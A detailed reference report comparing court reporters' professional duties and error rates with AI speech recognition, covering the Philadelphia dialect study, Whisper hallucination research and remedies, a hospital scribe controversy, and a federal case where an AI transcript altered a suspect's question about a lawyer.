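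Georgia based its rules for court reporters on NCRA's code, and the Georgia Board of Court Reporting's *Code of Professional Ethics* (2013) separates mandatory duties from guidelines. Its rules on competence are mostly guidelines. Reporters should accept an assignment only if they can produce an accurate transcript, and should otherwise withdraw and recommend someone who can. They do have a mandatory duty not to use a method they are not certified in. AAERT's *Code of Professional Ethics* has no rule about turning down work. It tells members to "strive to become and remain proficient" and to know their equipment well enough for simple troubleshooting.

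The Georgia and AAERT codes both require reporters to be fair to every participant and to avoid even the appearance of impropriety. Georgia's code also limits gifts to lawyers and clients to $50 per recipient a year, and AAERT's forbids members to offer advice or personal opinions.

Business ties are a bigger threat to impartiality than gifts. If an insurance company hires one firm to report all its depositions, the firm has a reason to keep the insurer happy, and the person suing the insurer may not know about the contract. NCRA's *Policies and Procedures Manual* requires reporters to tell everyone at a deposition about such a contract, who is involved, and what services the firm provides, so that the other side can object. Reporters must also offer comparable services to all parties. NCRA considers disclosure insufficient and lobbies for laws that limit or ban these contracts.

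Reporters must sometimes refuse a judge's request. NCRA's *Altering the official record* (1987), an ethics opinion revised in 2013, discusses a judge who regrets some remarks after a trial and tells the reporter to delete them. The reporter may not delete them, or even correct the judge's grammar, unless all the lawyers agree. A lawyer who wants to change remarks made at trial must ask the court. The opinion relies mainly on impartiality, presumably because a deletion that helps one side harms the other. Under Florida's rules, by contrast, an interpreter may omit something if the court directs it on the record.

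Errors like the one in *Carter* can be discovered only if someone keeps the original notes. Federal court clerks must keep them for at least ten years, and anyone may inspect them for free. Georgia's guideline is five years where no other rule applies, and AAERT's is three. However, a reporter appears to satisfy Georgia's guideline by keeping only an electronic copy of the transcript, and nobody could have discovered from such a copy that "Bob" was a misreading.

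### Bad grammar, interruptions and inaudible speech

Federal transcripts must include every word, with a few exceptions. U.S. Courts tells reporters to keep grammatical errors, misstatements and changes of thought as spoken. If a judge orders a remark struck, the remark and the order both stay in the transcript. Reporters normally omit false starts, stutters and "ums" to make the text easier to read, but they must keep them if leaving them out could change the meaning. The Delaware witness's "I don't know" and "I suppose" would stay because they are words. An "um" before "yes" is harder to judge because it may or may not express doubt.

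The reporter marks an interruption with a dash and uses a second dash where the speaker resumes. Lawyers are mainly responsible for noting gestures aloud. If a lawyer mentions that the witness nodded, the reporter can add "(Nods head up and down)". The parentheses show that these are the reporter's words, not the witness's.

For recordings, the guide calls the notes "inaudible" and "indiscernible" highly undesirable and allows them only where transcription is impossible. A typist working from a recording can't ask a witness to repeat an answer, as a reporter in the room can. The rule encourages typists to replay difficult passages, but it may also encourage guessing, and it doesn't provide a way to transcribe a word and mark it as uncertain. Interpreters have a clearer duty, because they must tell the judge about any impediment as soon as they notice it.

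Reporters don't fully agree on how much to tidy up. In the New Mexico case, a firm edited a reporter's deposition transcript and sent it out over the reporter's signature. The firm had changed nods and "uh-huhs" to "Yes". It had also joined interrupted questions, partly to save the lawyers money, since reporters charge by the page. In one passage, the lawyer asked whether the witness had been able to work at all, the witness said "Huh-uh", and the lawyer then added "while you were doing that". The firm's version showed the witness answering "No" to the complete question. The original answer might have meant that the witness couldn't work at any time, but the edited one covers only the period the lawyer specified.

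The board said reporting schools taught both approaches, and it did not choose between them. But it warned that joining questions could misrepresent what a witness knew. It also said the reporter should have the final say over edits and should not certify a transcript they had neither produced nor supervised. The rule on certification would also apply to a reporter who signed a machine's draft without checking it.

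### Speed and accuracy tests

Candidates for NCRA's basic qualification take three five-minute dictation tests, according to NCRA's *Registered Professional Reporter (RPR)*. They write literary material at 180 words a minute, jury instructions at 200, and questions and answers at 225. They then have 75 minutes to type up each test and must score at least 95 percent. The Texas Judicial Branch's *Court Reporters Certification* sets the same speeds and pass mark for the state exam. For reporters who provide live text, NCRA's *Certified Realtime Reporter (CRR)* requires 96 percent at 200 words a minute, with no editing.

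A pass mark of 95 percent allows a candidate 56 errors in a five-minute test at 225 words a minute, or 1,125 words in total. This is close to the best error rates of speech recognizers on spontaneous speech, which start at about 5 per 100 words. But the exam sets a minimum for a single hearing at high speed, whereas a working reporter can interrupt the speaker and check the draft against a recording before signing it.

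### The Philadelphia study

*Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019), the best-known test of working reporters, examined how well court reporters in Philadelphia transcribed African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. For example, "He be working" means that he usually works, not that he is working now.

Jones and Kalbfeld's blog post, also titled *Testifying While Black*, describes the design. Nine native speakers, four women and five men from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City, recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech. The 27 court reporters who took the test made up a third of the city's official pool, and all had to be certified at 95 percent accuracy. They heard each sentence twice, over loud, clear audio, and had ten seconds to write it down. They also had to paraphrase it in "classroom English", which is not part of their job. They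 said the sound was better than in court and that they had more than enough time.

On average, the court reporters got 82.9 percent of the words right and 59.5 percent of the sentences completely right. None reached 95 percent. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Study shows court reporters transcribe testimony by African Americans incorrectly* (2019) gives the total as 2,241 transcriptions, 83 for each reporter. In 31 percent of these, errors changed who did something, what they did, or when or where it happened.

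| Speaker | Transcript | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| He don't be in that neighborhood | We going to be in this neighborhood | A denial about one man becomes a plan involving several people |
| He a delivery man | He's Larry, man | A job becomes a name |
| It's a jam session you should go to | Only partly converted into English: this [HRA] jean [SHA] [TPHAO-EPB] to | No meaning is left |

The capital letters in the last transcript are raw shorthand for sounds roughly like "la", "sha" and "neen", which the reporter wrote down without recognizing the words. A reader can at least see that something is wrong. The other two transcripts are more dangerous because they look normal, as a speech recognizer's guesses do.

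The two accuracy figures also suggest that the errors clustered. If each word had an independent 82.9 percent chance of being right, a six-word sentence would be perfect only about a third of the time. The reporters did much better than that, so they probably got many sentences entirely right and badly garbled others. A witness could therefore learn little from an average error rate about the risk to any particular answer.

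The reporters did even worse at paraphrasing. Most of their paraphrases were wrong, though Jones and Kalbfeld give a success rate of 33 percent in one passage and a failure rate of 77 percent, which implies 23 percent success, in another. Some reporters transcribed every word of a sentence correctly but misunderstood it, and a few understood a sentence but transcribed it incorrectly. The reporters' race, education and years of experience made no significant difference to accuracy.

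The study is limited to one city, and the researchers chose most of the sentences because they contained features of the dialect, so ordinary testimony might produce fewer errors. The sentences also lacked context, and in court a reporter could ask a witness to repeat something. But Jones and Kalbfeld note that reporters are officially encouraged to ask and strongly discouraged in practice.

Such errors can do harm. The researchers got the idea for the study from the experience of Rachel Jeantel, who testified in George Zimmerman's trial for killing Trayvon Martin and had to defend herself against claims about what she had said in her deposition. Jones and two other linguists later listened to the recording and concluded that the transcript was wrong.

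The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the researchers wanted certification exams to test accuracy in the dialect. A later Philadelphia Inquirer article (2019) reported that they opposed using interpreters for the dialect's speakers, partly because an interpreter might undermine a witness's credibility. Jones also helped develop a training course for transcribers. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment since, and NCRA's three-part basic skills test still has no separate test of dialect.

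### Stenographers and tape recorders

*A Comparative Evaluation of Stenographic and Audiotape Methods* (Greenwood, Horney and colleagues, 1983) compared finished transcripts from real hearings. Congress ordered the test after the General Accounting Office, a congressional watchdog, argued in the early 1980s that federal courts should replace stenographers with tape recorders. Court staff ran tape recorders in twelve courtrooms while the official reporters worked as usual, and transcription companies typed transcripts from the tapes.

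The researchers compared 2,483 pages of these transcripts with the matching official pages. Panels of judges and lawyers picked out 744 differences that were likely to matter, for example in an appeal. When the researchers checked these against the tape, the audio-based version was right in 422 cases, the stenographer's in 198 and neither in 38. They could not settle the rest from the tape. By this count, the stenographers made about one important error every five pages, and the typists who worked from tape made about one every ten.

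The true error rates were probably higher, because the method rarely caught errors that both versions shared. Using the tape to judge which version was right may also have favored the typists. But even when the researchers decided every ambiguous or unintelligible passage in the stenographers' favor, the typists were right more often, by 62 to 38 percent. In a separate count of all errors, however, the stenographers were significantly more accurate in one of the eleven courts. They were also better at spelling.

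These results are over 40 years old, and only three of the 27 machine stenographers used computers to produce their transcripts. People typed both versions, so the results don't measure the accuracy of speech recognition. They do show that official transcripts contained important errors, and that a good recording could make up for the transcriber not having been in the room.

### NCRA's position on AI

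On February 24, 2026, NCRA's board adopted a new position on AI, according to the Journal of Court Reporting's *NCRA Board of Directors adopts new AI position statement* (2026). The statement accepts AI as a "supplemental tool" but says it cannot replace a "trained, certified, impartial human" in creating, preserving and certifying the official record. It also says the record must come directly from the reporter's own work.

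The board has since adopted best practices and guidelines on how AI relates to the stenographer's role. The Journal of Court Reporting's *NCRA COPE AI best practices and guidelines* (2026) lists two documents dated July 17, 2026, one with general guidance and one on AI notetakers, which are programs that listen to a meeting and produce their own transcript or summary. If a lawyer runs one during a deposition, there are two versions of the testimony, and nobody has certified the notetaker's. Based on the federal rule for live text, a sensible minimum would be to label the notetaker's version as unedited and leave it uncertified.

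At the same annual conference, NCRA's *AI Integration* (2026) session covered AI tools that help students edit and proofread transcripts, so the association is not trying to keep AI out of reporters' work altogether.

The profession has a financial interest in this debate. Federal reporters earn a salary and also charge the parties for transcripts, and according to NCRA's manual, reporters rely on selling copies for part of their income. In the 1983 study, a tape system cost the government an average of $18,604 a year, compared with $40,514 for a stenographer. Greenwood and colleagues also describe a 1978 study for the National Shorthand Reporters Association, as NCRA was then called, which suggested that Alaska, which recorded its courts on tape, could save 10 to 25 percent by switching to stenographers. The state's own figures indicated that tape cost less, and its legislative auditors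 suggested that it was saving up to $800,000 a year.

NCRA says that human oversight is essential for accuracy, context, reliability and "ethical stewardship of the record". Its statement gives no error rates for people or software, and the Philadelphia results are a reason not to assume that people are more accurate. NCRA's case is stronger on responsibility. A reporter can stop two people from talking at once, refuse a judge who wants a remark deleted, and explain under cross-examination how "whereupon" became "where Bob". Software can't meaningfully do the last of these. This supports having a responsible person, but not necessarily one who writes shorthand. A digital reporter or a transcriber who checks the whole text against the recording could also take responsibility for the transcript.

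### The seven duties

The table compares the interpreters' codes with the rules for court reporters. The seven duties are this reference's own summary, and no professional body publishes them as a list.

| Duty | Interpreters | Court reporters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave nothing out | Court, health care and AUSIT codes | U.S. Code and U.S. Courts, except for most "ums" and false starts | Strong |
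| Add nothing | Court and health care codes | U.S. Courts; reporters put their own notes in parentheses | Strong |
| Change nothing | Court, health care and AUSIT codes; meaning comes before literal wording | U.S. Courts and NCRA; practice differs on "uh-huh" | Strong on meaning, weaker on wording |
| Take no side | All, but health care interpreters may sometimes act as advocates | NCRA, Georgia Board of Court Reporting and AAERT | Strong in court |
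| Mark what is unclear | Court codes; the interpreter tells the judge | U.S. Courts; "inaudible" only as a last resort | Partial |
| Correct errors | Court codes and AUSIT | Courts can correct transcripts, but neither Georgia Board of Court Reporting nor AAERT states a separate duty | Weakest |
| Answer for the result | Oath in federal courts; honesty about qualifications | Signed certificate under the U.S. Code | Strong in aim, different in form |

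## Invented text in speech recognition: the Whisper studies

OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper is the clearest case of software failing the duty to add nothing. It transcribes most speech accurately, but its transcripts occasionally contain whole sentences that nobody said. OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022 for anyone to download and build into their own products, and many products still use it. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports about 4.6 million monthly downloads of the large-v3 version, eight times as many as its nearest open rival.

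### The *Careless Whisper* study

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, established the problem using recordings from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews with people who have aphasia and a control group who don't. Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that makes it harder for people to express themselves. Interviewers asked both groups to talk about their lives, retell fairy tales or describe pictures. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of English speech from 437 people into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each, 5,335 from speakers with aphasia and 7,805 from the control group.

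The researchers ran the segments through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023, because invented text tended to change from one run to the next while correct text stayed the same. A program picked out segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and Whisper's version was longer than the human reference, and the researchers checked these by hand. One speaker, for example, said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April, Whisper added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." In May, it instead added an instruction to dip sticks in egg wash.

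The researchers confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4 percent. Across both runs, 312 transcripts contained one, or about 1.2 percent of the total. The true rate was probably higher, because the program missed any sentence that Whisper invented identically in both runs.

The researchers classed 38 percent of the 312 transcripts as harmful. Of all the transcripts, about 19 percent contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13 percent made-up names, relationships or health conditions, and 8 percent false signs of authority, such as a web address. One speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and the transcript added that the boy killed "a number of people". Another mentioned a doctor's appointment, and the transcript continued, "What kind of handicap did she have?" The invented text harmed nobody in these research interviews, but readers of a police interview or a medical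 record would take such sentences for the speaker's own.

The 1 percent figure describes Whisper as it was in mid-2023. When the researchers retested the 187 segments that December, after OpenAI had updated the software, only 12 still produced hallucinations. In a random sample of 250 of the original segments, they found one new case.

### Why pauses lead to invented text

Whisper hallucinated on 1.7 percent of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2 percent of those from the control group. The gap remained when Koenecke and colleagues compared speakers of similar age, education and background. The most likely reason is that speakers with aphasia pause more. On average, 41 percent of each recording from the aphasia group contained no detectable voice, compared with 15 percent in the control group, and a larger share of silence was associated with a higher risk of hallucination.

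Pauses explain only part of the difference. In the researchers' statistical model, a 26-point increase in silence raises the odds of a hallucination by about 28 percent. Having aphasia raises them by about another 44 percent, although that estimate is less certain. The researchers suspect, but didn't test, that very old people, non-native speakers and people with voice disorders face a similar risk. The people most likely to have sentences invented for them may therefore also find it hardest to dispute the transcript.

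During a pause, the decoder has almost no sound to work from, so it chooses text mainly by which words usually follow one another in the training data. To output nothing, it has to end the transcript at once, but it was trained mostly to produce text. Whisper estimates the probability that a segment contains no speech, and the standard software uses this estimate to discard doubtful text. But the estimate comes from the same decoder that produces the text. Zolkepli also points out that vLLM, a program companies use to run Whisper at scale, has no setting for this check.

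Weak guidance from the audio probably only partly explains invented text. Sayed and colleagues bypassed individual stages of two NVIDIA recognizers. When they bypassed the last stage of the encoder, the text lost nearly all connection to the speech, but it came out as garbled fragments or endless repetition. None of the 354 outputs they classified was a fluent invention. They conclude that losing the connection to the audio is necessary for a hallucination but not sufficient. A decoder that is good at producing ordinary prose may also be needed, but the experiment didn't include Whisper and couldn't show where fluent inventions begin.

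### Tests on silence, noise and music

Recordings without speech make hallucinations easy to count, because the correct transcript is empty. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 such files, including traffic, animals, white noise and pure silence. The model produced words for 40.3 percent of them.

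Whisper often hallucinated the same phrases. "Thank you" accounted for a quarter of the hallucinations and "thanks for watching" for another tenth. Others included "subtitles by the amara org community", a credit from a volunteer subtitling site. The researchers infer that Whisper learned these phrases from video subtitles, where they often appear over music or silence at the end.

The length of a recording mattered more than the type of sound. When the researchers cut or extended 200 of the files to set lengths, Whisper produced text for 52 percent of them at 1 second, 12 percent at 10 seconds and 62 percent at 30 seconds. They also took 80 speech clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before or after the speech. When the added sounds lasted 30 seconds, they detected hallucinations in about 45 percent of the results. Adding silence of various lengths caused hallucinations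 in 17 percent. A witness who takes a long time to answer could produce a recording with similar silences.

These rates depend heavily on the settings and on what counts as a hallucination. In Zolkepli's tests, the same model produced words for 26 of 42 clips of near-silence (62 percent), 97 percent of 600 music clips and 90 percent of 1,168 clips of other sounds. If a single full stop counts as output, all three rates are 100 percent. None of these figures measures how often Whisper hallucinates in recordings of normal conversation, which are mostly speech.

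Test recordings that contain only speech can also hide the problem. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips where large-v3 repeated itself or wrote words over audio without speech. These errors appeared in 55 percent of clips from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips, and in 0.4 percent of those from GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube but keeps only the stretches with speech. A buyer who compares error rates on speech-only clips would learn little about what a recognizer does when no one is speaking.

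### Remedies and their cost

The simplest remedy is a voice detector, a separate program that removes stretches without speech before Whisper processes the audio. In Barański and colleagues' test on speech with added noise, a detector called SileroVAD cut the word error rate from 105 to 8 percent. They also tried deleting known hallucinations from the finished transcript. No detectable hallucinations remained, but the researchers detected hallucinations with the same phrase list and repetition check that they used to remove them, so the result is less impressive than it seems. They also had to leave "thank you" off the list because people really say it, so the filter misses the most common hallucination.

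Other researchers change what happens inside the model. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, compared the decoder's internal activity on non-speech clips that produced text with its activity on those that didn't. They identified the pattern that separated the two groups and subtracted it as Whisper ran, which makes the software more likely to reject a clip as containing no speech. They tried applying this to every clip and applying it only to clips that Whisper estimated might contain no speech. The table gives their results for large-v3, averaged over three collections of non-speech sounds, and the effect on clear audiobook recordings.

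| Method | Non-speech clips that produced text | Word error rate on clear speech | Clear speech rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Whisper | 47.2% | 4.1% | Almost none |
| Phrase filter | 44.1% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Voice detector | 5.2% | 2.7% | None |
| Subtraction on doubtful clips | 4.1% | 6.2% | 2.9% |
| Subtraction on all clips | 0.9% | 13.0% | 10.5% |

The older voice detector seems the better choice for a record of speech. The new method removes slightly more invented text but also omits some of what people said. Those losses could well be greater for someone who speaks faintly or haltingly than for audiobook narrators, who speak clearly.

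Two other methods reduce hallucinations without eliminating them. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) lowered large-v3's hallucination rate on non-speech audio from 87 to 27 percent by adjusting activity in the encoder (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*). *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that retraining reduced hallucinations by over 80 percent.

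Retraining can fail in the same way as the subtraction method. Zolkepli tested a Malaysian version of Whisper whose developers had added non-speech audio to its training. The model produced words for only 9 percent of the non-speech sounds, but it recovered 41 percent of short spoken phrases, compared with 70 percent for large-v3. It had learned to output less text whether or not anyone was speaking.

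To reduce hallucinations, Zolkepli collected phrases that Whisper often hallucinates, had a speech synthesizer read them aloud, and trained Whisper on these clips and on recordings whose correct transcript is empty. The best retrained model produced words for 1 of the 42 near-silent clips, down from 26, and recovered 83 percent of the spoken phrases. It still produced words for 48 percent of real recordings without speech, though this was a hard test because the clips came from recordings on which a model had already failed. The retrained model also made slightly more errors in English and considerably more across 58 languages.

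### Newer recognizers

Koenecke and colleagues found no hallucinations when they ran their 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI in 2023 and 2024, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them, so another system could have failed on different segments.

Later tests show that the problem is wider. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, tested seven recognizers on real speech, including very short utterances of under six words and sentences that they had cut off partway. Their hallucination rate counts transcripts whose meaning departs from what the speaker said. The English results were:

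| System | Short utterances | Cut-off sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 20.5% | 12.4% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 21.4% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 23.3% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.3% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.4% | 10.5% |
| Nova 2 | 36.3% | 7.8% |
| Scribe V1 | 38.5% | 10.9% |

Whisper was among the better systems here, but the measure can count even a single added "not", so these figures include ordinary mishearings as well as invented sentences. Under a stricter definition, Sayed and colleagues found few fluent inventions when they ran their two recognizers on other recordings from the same collection. In one of these, birds that "still look like a dinosaur" became something that looks like "a diamond sword". The short clips may also be hard for anyone to follow out of context, although human listeners averaged an error rate of only 4.7 percent across the collection.

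Recent speech recognizers built on language models also still produce text from noise. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an Alibaba study of whispered speech, tested several of them on 1,000 clips of machine hum, wind and similar noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25 percent of the clips, and Fun-ASR for 29 percent. The researchers' own model, which estimates how reliable the sound is and gives less weight to doubtful parts, did so for 4.5 percent. It also had the lowest error rate on whispered speech, so producing less text from noise doesn't have to mean missing faint speech. However, its training included 200 hours of pure noise, which may have given it an advantage on this test.

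OpenAI reports similar progress. In its internal test with background noise and silence, a transcription model from December 2025 produced about 90 percent fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2 and 70 percent fewer than earlier GPT-4o transcription models. These figures are relative, so customers can't tell from them how many hallucinations remain. OpenAI has since released three more audio models, announced in *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026).

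### Hospitals and deleted recordings

On October 26, 2024, the Associated Press published Burke and Schellmann's (2024) *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, an investigation of Whisper's use in hospitals and elsewhere. They interviewed more than a dozen engineers and researchers. One researcher found hallucinations in eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings, and a developer found them in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. Schellmann had also co-written *Careless Whisper*, so the two works aren't fully independent.

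Those rates can be consistent with the 1 percent in *Careless Whisper*, because that study counted segments averaging 10 seconds. If each segment has a 1.2 percent chance of a hallucination, independently of the others, a 15-minute recording has about a two-in-three chance of containing at least one, and an hour-long recording almost certainly contains one.

According to Burke and Schellmann, over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based AI scribe from Nabla. OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts" where errors could seriously affect outcomes. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company continually studies how to reduce hallucinations and uses feedback in its updates.

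Nabla's tool also erased the recordings, for what the company called "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected: "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth."

Nabla (2024) answered two days later in a blog post, *How Nabla uses Whisper*. It said it had trained its own model, based on Whisper, on 7,000 hours of medical recordings, and that clinicians review each note soon after the visit. Software also splits the note into individual facts and checks them against the transcript and information about the patient. The company argued that keeping every recording by default would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved. Clinicians could store a visit's audio if their employer allowed it and the patient consented.

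In a second post, Nabla (2024) reported that its model produced no hallucinations on the 187 segments from *Careless Whisper*. By December 2023, Whisper itself produced none on 175 of those segments, so a perfect score is weak evidence of how Nabla's model performs on new recordings. The earlier comparison with rival services has the same weakness.

The privacy argument is reasonable, since recordings of consultations are highly sensitive. But without the recording, Nabla's fact check can't detect invented text in the transcript, and the clinician has only memory to check it against. Other software can't easily replace the recording either. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) found that language models became much worse at spotting Whisper's hallucinations when they had no reference transcript to compare with. Nabla said users had never reported hallucinations as a significant issue,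 but users can report only the errors they notice. The judge in *Carter* could correct "where Bob" because the reporter still had the shorthand. Keeping the audio at least until the clinician has approved the note would allow a similar check without storing it indefinitely.

Burke and Schellmann quote Christian Vogler of Gallaudet University, who is deaf and warns that Deaf and hard-of-hearing people can't identify invented text hidden in the rest of a caption. A saved recording helps them only if someone else checks the captions against it.

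### What a court reporter would do

A court reporter who can't make out an answer can ask the witness to repeat it, and a typist working from a recording can write "inaudible". Either way, readers don't mistake a guess for testimony. Human reporters make serious errors too, such as the Philadelphia transcript that turned "He a delivery man" into "He's Larry, man". But that reporter misheard something the speaker said, whereas a reporter has no reason to type a sentence during a silent pause.

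Software could also mark doubtful passages. Whisper already estimates whether a segment contains speech, and Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest flagging uncertain segments for human review instead of discarding them. The usual tests give developers little reason to do this. Xu and colleagues, for instance, included clips of faint speech masked by noise and counted any text as a hallucination if the words were impossible to transcribe. Under that rule, a system would fail if it wrote "inaudible" but pass if it gave no sign that anyone had spoken.

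## A police interview mistranscribed by AI: United States v. Smith

In a federal case in Michigan, an AI transcript turned a suspect's question about a lawyer into what looked like a demand for one. Two detectives from the city of Taylor interviewed Smith on August 1, 2025, the day after his arrest in a child exploitation case. The government later gave the defense and the court an AI-generated transcript in which Smith says, "But I need to have an attorney here." On the recording, he asks, "Do I need to have an attorney here?"

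Smith asked the court to suppress his statements, which would have kept prosecutors from using them to prove their case. Judge Terrence Berg refused on June 15, 2026. eDiscovery Today, a blog about electronic evidence, quotes the order at length.

### The rule on asking for a lawyer

Before police question a suspect in custody, they must give the Miranda warnings about the right to remain silent and the right to a lawyer. Under *Edwards v. Arizona* (1981), officers must stop questioning at once if the suspect clearly asks to have a lawyer present. In *Davis v. United States* (1994), the US Supreme Court decided what happens when the request is unclear. Davis, a sailor, had said during questioning, "Maybe I should talk to a lawyer." The court held that this was not a request, and that officers may continue until a suspect clearly makes one. It added that asking the suspect to clarify is often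 good practice, but did not require it. Four of the nine justices thought officers should stop and clarify, according to Police Magazine.

Under this rule, the first word of Smith's sentence mattered. "Do I need to have an attorney here?" is a question, whereas "But I need to have an attorney here" sounds like a request. If Smith had said the latter, the judge might have suppressed everything he said afterward. A month later, the Michigan Supreme Court upheld the suppression of statements that a suspect made after invoking the right to counsel, according to the State Bar of Michigan's summary, *People v. Fenderson* (2026).

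Smith might have lost even with the wrong word. Patrice (2026) argues in *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel* that courts have made the right to a lawyer very hard for ordinary people to invoke, and considers this a bigger problem than the software's mistake.

Judge Berg applied the *Davis* rule to Smith, but the holding in *Davis* concerns suspects who have already waived their rights, and Smith seems to have asked his question while a detective was still reading him his. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* explains that an earlier case, *Shabaz v. United States*, raised the question of whether the rule also covers a first request made before any waiver.

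### How the judge found the error

The judge listened to the recording. In a footnote, he quoted the sentence from the transcript, called it "not correct" and gave the question Smith had actually asked. He noted that no court reporter had reviewed or verified the transcript and the government had supplied it "for convenience in following the audio recording". He ruled that Smith had not unambiguously asked for a lawyer and had knowingly and voluntarily waived his rights. As in *Carter*, the court could correct the error because the original record existed.

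This error favored the defendant, so the prosecution had good reason to check the transcript. The opposite error would have been more dangerous. If Smith had said "But I need to have an attorney here" and the software had written "Do I" instead of "But I", the transcript would have supported the prosecution, and a defense lawyer who read only the transcript might have seen no reason to play the recording.

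Neither eDiscovery Today nor Patrice names the software. The error was probably a mishearing rather than an invention, because "but I" can sound a lot like "do I" in fast American speech. A court reporter could have made the same mistake, but would also have had to certify the transcript. Patrice suggests that having an independent reporter check AI transcripts could save judges and lawyers a lot of time.

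Word error rate (WER) gives little indication of how serious this mistake was. Smith's question has eight words and the software got one wrong, so the WER for the sentence is 12.5 percent. In an otherwise perfect transcript of a 6,000-word interview, the same mistake would give a WER of about 0.02 percent, which almost any buyer would consider excellent. The best system on the Open ASR Leaderboard has a WER of 5 to 12 percent on spontaneous speech, which would mean 300 to 720 errors in an interview of that length.

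Punctuation can matter just as much. Suppose Smith had said "I need to have an attorney here?" with a rising voice, and the software had ended the sentence with a period. The transcript would again show a demand instead of a question, but the leaderboard would count no error, because it removes punctuation before scoring.

### Errors that look and sound right

Harrington and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how often software makes this kind of mistake. They used recordings of 13 men aged 19 to 29 from Bradford and Leicester, England, who wore microphones and talked in pairs in a quiet room about subjects such as hobbies and daily life. The researchers cut each recording to about five minutes of one man's voice and transcribed it with CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper that, according to its developers, hallucinates less and captures nearly every "um".

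The software made 1,341 errors, equivalent to about 10 percent of the content. Substitutions accounted for 59 percent of the errors, deletions for 37 percent and insertions for 4 percent. The researchers found only one error resembling a hallucination, a 15-word remark that appeared twice. Omissions were a bigger problem, and in one place the software left out 11 seconds of speech, or around 50 words.

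Of the substitutions, 88.5 percent did not keep the original meaning. The researchers point out that a change in meaning isn't always a significant one, but some of their examples would matter in a police interview:

| Spoken | Transcript | Possible effect in an interview |
|---|---|---|
| I did look at that | I didn't look at that | An admission becomes a denial |
| both of us | both of you | The speaker is no longer involved |
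| When's he coming? | When did you come in? | A question about another man becomes one about the listener |
| You can get Ur- do Urdu in Bradford | You can do it in Brazil | The events move to another continent |

About half of the substitutions made no sense in context, so a reader can at least tell that something is wrong. For example, "British Gas, NPower", the names of two energy companies, became "British cars and power". The more dangerous errors changed the meaning but made sense and resembled the sounds on the recording. These made up 26.5 percent of the substitutions, or roughly 210 errors in 65 minutes of speech, about three a minute. The "But" in Smith's transcript is an error of this kind.

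Names were unreliable too. The software got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16 and "Leicester" 8 times out of 13, so a name that was correct on one page could be wrong on the next. "Barnoldswick", a town in the north of England, became "battles were considered". Even the transcript with the fewest errors had two wrong place names. The software also used the wrong pronoun 17 times in otherwise correct passages, and readers may find these errors especially hard to spot.

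The software also supplied words for 57 of the 69 passages that the researchers could not make out. It left out the other 12 without marking a gap, and it marked none of the 69 as unclear.

These results come from one open-source system and 13 young men, and the developers have since released CrisperWhisper 2.0. Judging whether an error changes the meaning is also partly subjective. But the conditions were better than in most police work, and the true number of errors may be higher because the researchers made their reference transcripts by correcting the software's drafts and missed several errors in the first rounds of checking. They recommend that organizations test a system on realistic recordings from their own work before relying on it.

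### Body cameras and police interviews

Body-camera recordings are harder to transcribe because they often include traffic, radios and several people talking at once. The officer wears the camera, so the person being questioned is usually farther from the microphone.

In *AI vs. human transcription*, Reid, Abeyta and colleagues (2026) compared AI transcripts with human-edited ones for 176 body-camera videos from a large US police department, about 23 hours of footage from 73 incidents. The AI transcripts contained much of the same wording but were noticeably worse at identifying who was speaking, especially in scenes with several people. This is a serious weakness in evidence, because a transcript that attributes an officer's "You had the knife" to a bystander makes the officer's words look like a witness's statement. The researchers consider AI transcripts suitable for searching large collections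 of footage, but not for replacing human transcripts where it matters who said what. They measured how similar the two texts were, which doesn't show how often the human version was wrong.

Smaller tests have produced very high error rates. Senthil and Fokoué (2026), in *Enhancing Law-Enforcement Audio Transcription*, collected 53 body-camera videos from public broadcasts and tested Whisper-base, one of the smallest versions of Whisper, on six of them. Its WER was 61.9 percent. One speaker said "on North Ammon Road headed south", and the transcript had only "on Am south". After the researchers trained a small set of additional parameters on other videos from the collection, the WER fell to 37.3 percent and the road name was correct. Error rates by type of scene ranged from 38 percent for routine traffic stops to 79 percent for crash scenes.

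A department that buys a current product should expect better results than these. But *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports a word error rate of 32.4 percent for WhisperX, another system based on Whisper, though the body-camera sample was only 484 words. Cleaning up the audio with speech-enhancement software consistently increased the errors, and adjusting the volume worked better.

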